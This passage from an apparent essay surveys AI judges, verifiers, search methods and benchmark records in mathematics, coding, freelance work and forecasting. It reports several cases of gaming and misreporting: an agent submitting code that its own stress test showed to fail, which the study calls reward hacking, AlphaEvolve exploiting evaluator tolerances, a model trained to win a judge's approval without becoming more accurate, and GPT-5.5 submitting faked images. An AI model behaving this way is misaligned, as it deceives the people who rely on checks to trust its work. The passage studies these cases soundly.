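Extra compute can therefore improve the model that judges answers as well as the one that writes them, although most of the gain came from the first eight judgements. The best version was still far from reliable. It agreed with human preferences 67.2 per cent of the time on one benchmark, where guessing would give about 50. It scored 63.2 per cent on a benchmark of correctness, below the 66.7 per cent of a conventional reward model that outputs only a number. The training needed answers with known rankings, so the method extends existing judgements to new requests rather than replacing them.

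### Finer scores and pairwise tournaments

A judge model that prints a score from 1 to 5 often gives two different answers the same score. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge tied in 27 per cent of comparisons. Their method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a 60 per cent chance to a 4 and 40 per cent to a 5, the answer scores 4.4 instead of 4.

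Two attempts to speed up a database query illustrate the effect. Only the successful attempt had compared its results with the original query's on the real database. In 100 repeated judgements, the judge using a five-point scale preferred the successful attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. Breaking those ties with coin flips would make it right about 56 times. With averaged probabilities and a 20-point scale, the judge was right 77 times and wrong 23 times.

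The method also repeats each judgement and splits it into three questions, about the specification, the form of the output and signs of errors in the logs. When the judge compared a successful attempt with a failed one, making 16 judgements instead of one raised its accuracy from 74.7 to about 77.5 per cent. Each question alone gave between 75.2 and 76.4 per cent, and combining all three gave 78.3. These gains are modest, and Kwok and colleagues note that repetition averages out random error but not consistent bias.

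To choose among many attempts, the method compares them in pairs. Comparing every pair is expensive, so it runs a shorter tournament:

1. It arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbours. Each attempt appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancels out any preference for a position.
2. It takes the few attempts with the best results as pivots.
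3. It compares every attempt with every pivot and returns the one with the best average result.

With 20 attempts and three pivots, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, to judge five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. Using the judge's choices raised the success rate from 83.1 to 86.5 per cent, which was 38 per cent of the possible gain, since perfect choices would have given 92.1 per cent. On software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among one attempt from each of three models and reached 78.2 per cent. The three models averaged 76.1 per cent, but the best scored 76.8, so selection gained only 1.4 points over using that model alone. On simulated work with patient records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2 to 73.3 per cent.

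The method's largest advantage over an ordinary judge was in robotics, where the judge compared two videos and picked the robot that had made more progress. The model was right 70.8 per cent of the time when it simply printed scores, and 87.4 per cent of the time with the new method. A reward model trained specially on robot data was right 81.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, since no simple program can measure progress in a video and nobody had trained the judge for the task.

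Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to monitor agents as they work, but it seems less trustworthy for this purpose. In coding tasks, the score tended to rise as an agent took more steps, almost as steadily in failed attempts (rank correlation 0.77) as in successful ones (0.85). The score therefore seems to partly reflect how much the agent has done, whether or not the work is going well.

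### Checking the result itself

A judge that reads a record of the work has to infer whether the result is right. Sun, Chen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier that inspects the result. It works roughly as follows:

1. A program replays the attempt's commands to recreate the files it left behind.
2. A model turns the attempt into a list of specific claims.
3. Another model writes the requirements for the final result without seeing the attempt, so that the attempt can't lower the standard.
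4. A critic model looks for gaps, such as a result that would meet every requirement and still fail the task.
5. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the evidence.
6. A fixed program combines the evidence into a verdict, which ranges from "verified" to "refuted".

One requirement for the organiser's function might be that nobody receives two copies. The verifier could then run the function on a list containing both Ana@club.org and ana@club.org. The purpose stated in the prompt could thus lead to a test that the organiser hadn't thought to write.

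One reason for this design was that the scores from LLM-as-a-Verifier barely separated the candidates. Sun and colleagues scored 180 attempts at 36 tasks, all of which had both successful and failed attempts, and 139 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 of the tasks, the top two scores differed by less than 0.02, so a little noise could change which attempt ranked first.

The bunching may look worse than it is, however. The tournament takes the difference d between two attempts' scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and converts it into a probability of winning:

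1 / (1 + e^(-d))

A lead of 0.2 becomes a probability of only 0.55, and a perfect score against a score of zero becomes 0.73. If the 180 scores are averages of these probabilities, as the set-up suggests, many would lie near 0.5 even when the judge's scores differed clearly. Whether the best attempt ranks first matters more. Sun and colleagues tested this on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each.

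| Method | Successes on all 89 tasks | Successes on the 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same model | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published version | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The six-task lead over the same model is decent evidence that inspecting results helps, but the two-task lead over the best published version could easily be chance. The scoring rule also counted a task as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct, which favours a method that sorts attempts into a few grades. Verifying an attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three.

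The verifier can also give feedback while an agent is still working. With this feedback, the same agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 cybersecurity tasks instead of 37. Across all three sets, it solved 30 tasks only with feedback and 9 only without it. But runs with feedback took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not test how the agent would do if it spent the extra time working alone.

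In one case the verifier was stricter than the benchmark. The task was to compute the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a small matrix faster than a well-known library, with answers that satisfied a stated equation. One program used a shortcut that fails when the numbers in the matrix differ enormously in size. It passed the benchmark's tests, which used ordinary random numbers. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the equation didn't hold. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The shortcut is valid in exact arithmetic, so it may have begun as an honest mistake, but the agent submitted the program even though its own stress test had revealed a failure of this kind.

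The verifier chose wrongly on six of the mixed tasks. On two, it approved a failed attempt after checking it against files that the attempt had produced. On two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. One of these tasks named three software libraries, and the verifier rejected a working program for also importing a basic module that comes with Python. A stronger model corrected some of the other errors but still made both of these kinds. The verifier read tasks too literally even though people had hoped that stating goals in ordinary language would prevent this.

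### A tournament of scientific ideas

Finding a new and useful scientific hypothesis is a very open-ended task. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, uses a tournament to search for one. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Gemini models then propose hypotheses, criticise them with the help of web searches, and debate them in pairs to pick winners. The system converts the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess, then refines the top hypotheses and feeds common criticisms into the next round.

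Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more computation. On 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses came to be rated higher than the experts' best guesses, with no sign of the ratings levelling off. But the system's own models judge the debates that determine the ratings, so the rising ratings are direct evidence only that later hypotheses are better at winning those debates. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent ground truth.

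The experts' assessments were much less decisive. They ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference that small could easily be luck. Co-Scientist also had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Four language models acting as judges all preferred it too, but their judgments may be biased in the same way as the tournament's.

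The laboratory results were more encouraging. Cancer specialists reviewed the 30 top-ranked ideas for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs and chose five drugs to test, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this disease, and one of the three they tested worked. That drug, KIRA6, was 18 times more potent against one line of leukaemia cells than against non-cancerous control cells. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control cells were. In other work, two of three proposed treatments for liver scarring were effective in lab-grown tissue. The system also proposed, in two days, an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria, and it matched a discovery its users had made but not yet published.

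These results show that Co-Scientist can produce ideas worth testing, but not that its higher-rated ideas are more likely to work, because specialists chose from the top of the ranking and nobody tested ideas from the bottom. A laboratory could settle this by testing random samples of ideas from both ends.

### Search without a verifier

Some researchers try to do without a verifier altogether. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (November 2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, have a model train itself for a single hard programming problem. One copy of the model writes related practice problems along with programs that solve them. Running those programs gives the expected outputs, so each practice problem has its own tests even though the original problem has none. Another copy trains on the practice problems and then attempts the original. The copy that writes the problems earns a reward of

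1 - 2 × |s - 0.5|

where s is the share of attempts that solve the practice problem. The reward is highest for problems that the other copy solves half the time.

Self-play raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on recent contest problems by 35 percentage points, without any verifier for the original problem. The test used problems that the model had solved at least once in 512 attempts, but in fewer than 70 per cent of them. On problems it had solved in 10 per cent of attempts or fewer, the gain was about zero. Self-play seems able to make a model reliable at something it can already do sometimes, but not to teach it something it almost never gets right. It also only loosely counts as inference-time compute, since the model trains again for every problem.

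Kong, Hui and colleagues (August 2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, rely on the model's own confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities of the likeliest next words. Simply picking the most confident answer can be worse than picking at random. On one mathematics competition, it cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 76.5 to 68.0 per cent. On hard problems, the most confident answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model had settled on one approach too early. Kong and colleagues therefore favour reasoning that starts uncertain and ends confident, using the score

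final confidence - 3 × initial confidence

Picking the best of 64 answers by this score, calculated over the reasoning alone, raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench programming problems from 65.7 to 69.7 per cent. When the score was calculated over the whole output instead, accuracy fell to 62.2 per cent. Even the reasoning-only score is a weak guide on hard problems, where it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one only about 62 per cent of the time.

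Neither method needs a check for the question being answered, but the researchers validated both on tasks with known answers. Self-play also needs a way to run programs and grade the practice problems, and nothing comparable could grade practice notes to subscribers. A developer could calculate the confidence score for the organiser's note, but nobody has shown that a model's confidence follows the same pattern for a good apology as for a correct program.

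*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for open-ended work such as stories and essays. The researchers start with a good existing text and search for a plan that makes it as predictable as possible to a language model, then train another model on such plans. This avoids judging new writing, but the search still relies on predictability as a measure. Someone also has to identify the good texts, and for some of them the researchers relied on upvotes from an online community.

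*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to test the same search method on both short-answer questions and open-ended reports. Its agent proposes up to five directions for a web search, explores each separately and compares the evidence before answering. The table shows the gain over a single search, in points on each benchmark's own scale.

| Model | Factual questions (English) | Factual questions (Chinese) | Forecasts | Research reports |
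|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 13.3 | 14.9 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

The research reports, which the benchmark grades with rubrics, gained far less than any other type of task. The lack of a check can't fully explain this, because nobody can check a forecast when the agent makes it, and forecasts gained almost as much as factual questions. Exploring five directions may matter less for a report, which earns partial credit for many separate points, than for a short answer, which can depend entirely on one early choice of direction. The rubrics may also have missed some real improvement.

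### When understanding the goal is enough

A rubric or a judge lets search pursue more goals, but selection still favours answers that benefit from errors in the scoring. An optimist can accept this and argue that a judge will make few serious errors if it understands the written goal.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, and kept its accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. The share of answers that the judge approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou found the same problem in code and competition mathematics when using best-of-n selection without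 any training.

The judges in this experiment accepted wrong answers because seeing a plausible answer influenced their verdicts, not because they misunderstood the goal, which was a correct answer. Asking a judge to recompute the answer didn't help, and it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. When Zhou made it commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown, that figure fell to 1.2 per cent. A judge whose answer is independent can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate.

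This remedy depends on having one right answer to compare against. A judge could write its own note to subscribers, but an equally good note might look completely different. The judge could instead commit to a list of requirements before reading any drafts, as Agent-as-a-Verifier does. An attractive draft then can't change the requirements, although it can still influence the judge's opinion of whether it meets them.

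A judge that understands the goal is therefore most likely to be enough when it can also get independent evidence about the result. It can get this evidence by running the organiser's function on awkward addresses, and it can choose better addresses if it understands why nobody should receive two copies. The written goal then influences which program the organiser receives, and the choice is less biased towards whatever the original tests happened to measure.

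A judge that relies only on the draft and its own sense of what sounds right shifts the problem without solving it. If the organiser wants to reassure subscribers, the judge will tend to choose notes that sound reassuring to a language model, whether or not they reassure subscribers. When Pan and colleagues had a model revise essays for a judge, a shared written rubric did not prevent this kind of drift.

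A judge's errors also matter more when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used to choose among a few drafts. Kwok and colleagues already use their verifier's scores as a training reward. The practice is attractive because it let a robot-control model learn a task with about 1.8 times fewer steps.

Better models should leave less room for exploiting the judge. Zhou proves that the gap between the judge's approval rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, the model was right about 84 per cent of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. For open-ended work, though, nobody can easily measure how often a model is wrong, so a developer can't tell how much room for exploitation remains.

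## The record in mathematics, software, forecasting and paid work

If easy, reliable checks matter as much as the experiments suggest, AI should have advanced fastest where results are easiest to check. Two AI researchers made roughly this prediction in 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei claimed that how easy it is to train AI on a task depends on how easy the results are to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy wrote in *Verifiability* that ordinary programming automates what people can specify, while machine learning automates what they can verify.

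Wei named five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks true quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Both writers were thinking mainly of training, but these properties also make best-of-n sampling work. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Mathematics fits that description well, but freelance work and forecasting fit it less easily.

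### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, depends on an automatic check at every stage. It uses language models to improve a computer program over many generations. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple geometrical example, in which the program proposes centres for a set of circles and the aim is to make their radius as large as possible. The search runs as follows:

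1. A person writes a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program, which is usually naive, and an evaluator that scores any program's output.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs each new program. In the circle example, it rejects malformed output, works out the radius that the proposed centres allow and returns that number as the score.
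5. The system adds the best valid programs to its database and goes back to step 2.

If the search always built on the best program so far, it could get stuck in one approach, so the system also preserves some variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to code for computing on encrypted data, describes two ways to do this. The system can evolve several separate populations, or it can keep good programs of different lengths and complexities.

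The description in step 1 is a prompted goal, which the language model uses when proposing changes, but only the evaluator determines which programs are kept. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They could state the problem in words on the first day, but they still had to formalise what they meant.

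Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. It also found loopholes in evaluators, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Terence Tao, who worked on the project, described a case on his blog in which AlphaEvolve had to place points so that each one had four others at exactly the same distance from it. The evaluator accepted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points so close together that the differences fell within it. Tao's remedy was to use exact arithmetic, or to score every uncertain measurement at its worst possible value.

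So even in geometry, where the right answer is not in dispute, people had to work hard to build a check that held up under the search. Thousands of generations of selection revealed a fault in that evaluator that ordinary wrong answers probably never would have, as the theory of rare, large errors would predict.

AlphaEvolve is also limited to things that an evaluator can score. *Evolving Local Corrections* points out that AlphaEvolve did not prove theorems in those experiments, and that mathematicians still had to turn the patterns it found into general statements and prove them. For one of the 67 problems, a question from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it found an optimal arrangement of tiles. The arrangement is easy to check, but a full answer also needs a proof that no other arrangement does better.

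### Proofs that a computer has checked

Later systems do write such arguments. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI gave the proof, written for the Lean proof checker, to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who held it back from publication while they worked on questions Lean could not settle.

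In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones. By 25 November they had accepted the result, but with two criticisms. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that its theory was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

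Lean could not have detected the missing credit, because a proof checker has no information about where an idea came from. Mathematicians care a great deal about credit, partly because it helps readers decide what to study next and partly because careers depend on it. A developer could write a separate check for attribution, but it would need the kind of judgement the committee supplied.

The weak theorem is a more general problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, gives an example in two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. But the whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof of it.

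This example is harmless because nobody can prove it. A search will fail if a misstatement makes the theorem false, but it can succeed if the misstatement makes the theorem too easy. A system that tries many theorems and reports those it proves will therefore tend to report the ones that were made too easy. The proof checker's false-positive rate is essentially zero for the statement it receives, but it can be well above zero for the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

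It is still unclear how common such mismatches are. In October OpenAI released hundreds of other mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, in about 38 of those cases, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary, though the corollary is itself impressive. The larger risk is that readers will see "checked in Lean" and assume that the main theorem was checked.

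Reading the statement can be laborious too. Axiom, an AI company, formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the author's computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

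### Records and ideas

Elliptic curves, the graphs of equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, offer a purer case of search. A curve may have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and its rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate them all, apart from a finite number of exceptions. High ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies, a Harvard mathematician, found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Anthropic's Claude beat the old record in days. By November searchers had found three curves of rank at least 32.

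Readers can check these results directly. *Rank ≥ 32* prints one of the curves along with 32 solutions, and software can confirm that each solution lies on the curve and that the solutions are independent. A curve with 32 independent solutions has a rank of at least 32, regardless of how anyone found it or what they intended.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports one searcher's estimate that he and others have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves. All the new records used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well, so the search has added some new mathematics. But mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have an upper limit, and the people closest to the search see no sign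 of an idea that would settle the question.

Lean could check a proof that ranks are unbounded, just as it checked the Yang–Mills proof, but the question lacks Wei's last property, a score that rises with partial progress. A searcher who gets from rank 31 to 32 knows that the method is working, while someone with half an idea about unbounded ranks gets no such signal. The lack of a score makes a proof harder to find, though AI has proved other theorems without one.

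### Code that passes and code that a maintainer would accept

Tests can check part of what people want from software with little effort. For about two years the standard measure was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software that counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) records that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. As a result, a difference of a few points near the top no longer meant much.

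Even accurate tests don't check everything a project's maintainers want. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's changes passed the maintainers' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of those the researchers reviewed was ready to merge. Typical faults were inadequate tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The sample was small, and the model is now old.

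FrontierCode is a larger-scale attempt to measure mergeability. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that each task took over 40 hours and that the false-positive rate is 81 per cent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them, and such a change scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted total of all the criteria, so a model's average score is not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge.

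The second version came out in October 2026 with stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the new benchmark and on the previous one, FrontierCode 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
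| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good engineer would infer without being told. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition's engineers think that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a user wants from a short one. This weakness is a problem for anyone who hoped that ordinary language would be enough to state a goal.

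The table fits that view, since models that scored similarly under the looser criteria scored further apart under the stricter ones. However, the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89 per cent more lines of code on average, so some of the spread may come from size rather than unstated requirements. The benchmark is also stricter than real projects. In 80 per cent of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because auditing found edge cases that the original missed.

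FrontierCode shows how experts can make judgement checkable by writing criteria in advance. The first version had 150 tasks, which at 40 hours each took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. Wei expected this, and noted that preparing an answer key or a test suite makes later checks easy. A developer can reuse such criteria in thousands of training runs, but the newsletter organiser, who will ask for the duplicate-removing function once, won't spend 40 hours writing criteria for it.

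### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index is the best counterexample to a simple version of the prediction. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, among them architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's own work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. No program can make that decision reliably, but the best score has risen very quickly:

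| Date | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's comparison in November put both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent, well below the top figure but more than eight times the best score of a year earlier. The few successes when the index launched were mostly in creative work, especially with audio and images, which is not where a theory based on checking would first predict success.

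Part of the rise came from the way the agents worked. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the July results, describes newer models "paired with stronger agent scaffolding", the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The process used inference-time compute to improve open-ended work, with the second agent as a fallible verifier.

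*AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元 on the same update, adds that the critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the client's brief point by point. The loop continued until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop is why larger budgets produced better work, although it doesn't seem to have run the same models without the loop.

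The centre also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times its true score and GPT-5.5 nearly three times. Opus 4.8's true score of 8.3 per cent would have appeared as about 21 per cent. In one case GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. According to 新智元, the centre explained that judging such work is itself hard for an agent, which has to operate professional software and think like a client.

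A critic can evidently be useful even if it is a poor judge of when work is good enough. If it points out that a floor plan lacks a door, the agent can add one without relying on the critic's overall score. This is probably why revising in response to criticism can improve open-ended work that would be hard to improve with best-of-n.

Models do less well on other tests of office work. Epoch AI gives them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including both of these models, and none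 met its employee standard. A model can earn two thirds of the marks for a chart that nobody would publish, because the missing third may include whatever makes the work usable.

The gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in paid work looks very wide in absolute terms, because AI has settled questions that defeated the best mathematicians for decades and still fails most ordinary freelance projects. Whether the gap is widening depends on the scale, since there is no common unit for comparing a Millennium Prize problem with a floor plan. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, while a benchmark that models have already solved cannot record any improvement. Kapoor and his co-authors could reasonably reply that AI's mathematical ability improved more in the same period than any benchmark shows.

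The freelance projects also differ from mathematics in requiring agents to see well, handle dozens of file types and operate programs designed for people. An agent that can't use 3D software will fail a modelling project even if a perfect verifier is available.

### Forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but AI has improved at forecasting about as fast as at anything else. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups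 are betting on AI to predict the future*.

This counts against the idea that extra compute helps only where a verifier is available at the moment of answering. A forecasting bot can do more research, and it can make several forecasts and average them. Suppose each forecast's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance equal to this fraction of the original:

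ρ + (1 - ρ)/n

If the correlation between forecast errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance to 55 per cent of a single forecast's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 50.5 per cent. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few forecasts, much as it does with voting on mathematics problems, and the remaining error is common to all the forecasts. Neither method helps with notes to subscribers.

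Forecasting is weaker evidence against the claims of Wei and Karpathy, because those claims concern training. Every question on Metaculus eventually has an answer, and developers can train and test models on thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known. Of the properties on Wei's list, forecasting has objective truth, but checking a forecast is slow and noisy, since an event to which a bot gave a 30 per cent chance may well happen without the bot having made a mistake. Scoring a large number of questions averages out that noise. The organiser has no comparable collection of past notes whose effects on subscribers are known.

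A task can be called "checkable" because a verifier is available when the model answers or because one was available during training. Mathematics and programming often have both, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse. Forecasting has a verifier only during training, and that seems to have been enough for models to improve at it.

### What people hand over

Records of how people use AI give mixed evidence for the claim that people will delegate checkable work to it and come to favour such work.

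*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing made up about 40 per cent of work-related messages in mid-2025, while programming was only 4.2 per cent of all messages. People evidently used AI for work that no program can check. But about two thirds of the writing requests asked the model to edit, translate or criticise text the user had supplied. In these cases the user was acting as the verifier, since someone who wrote the original can judge an edited version fairly easily.

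Companies' use leaned more towards code. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 44 per cent of the use of Claude through its programming interface, compared with 36 per cent in the chat application. Users handed over a whole task in about 77 per cent of the use through the interface, against roughly half in the chat application. Both differences are what one would expect if firms automate what they can test, but they would probably appear even if nobody cared about checking, because the people who use a programming interface are mostly programmers and Claude had a strong reputation for coding.

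More recent evidence is thinner. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. The wider range of work is mild evidence that AI use is not narrowing to tasks that are easy to check. A September report on Anthropic's research and development rated Claude as the "lead" for 26 per cent of the work, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), but none of the work was fully autonomous, even though the field has many automatic tests.

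The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows on a small scale how a measure can attract effort. In June 2026 David Renshaw, of an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, set up a public leaderboard for these curves and called the search "a juicy problem to throw computational resources at". Searchers have since found thousands of curves of rank 30 and above. There is no leaderboard for ideas about whether ranks are bounded. The search probably hasn't displaced work on that question, because many of the searchers are enthusiasts who might otherwise have done no mathematics, and their results may help whoever eventually answers it.

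Researchers could settle the matter with a record of how organisations divided staff time and money before and after adopting AI, with each kind of work rated for how easily its results can be checked. Without one, they would struggle to distinguish a firm that automates testing and neglects design from one that automates testing and gives the time saved to its designers.

### Why the record cannot isolate inference-time compute

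The record shows reasonably well what AI can do in each field, but it is much weaker evidence of the cause, because almost everything changed at once. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes that OpenAI also used a model it had not released. Nobody outside the company can tell how much inference-time compute contributed, because that model might have succeeded with a hundred agents, or an older one might have failed with a million.

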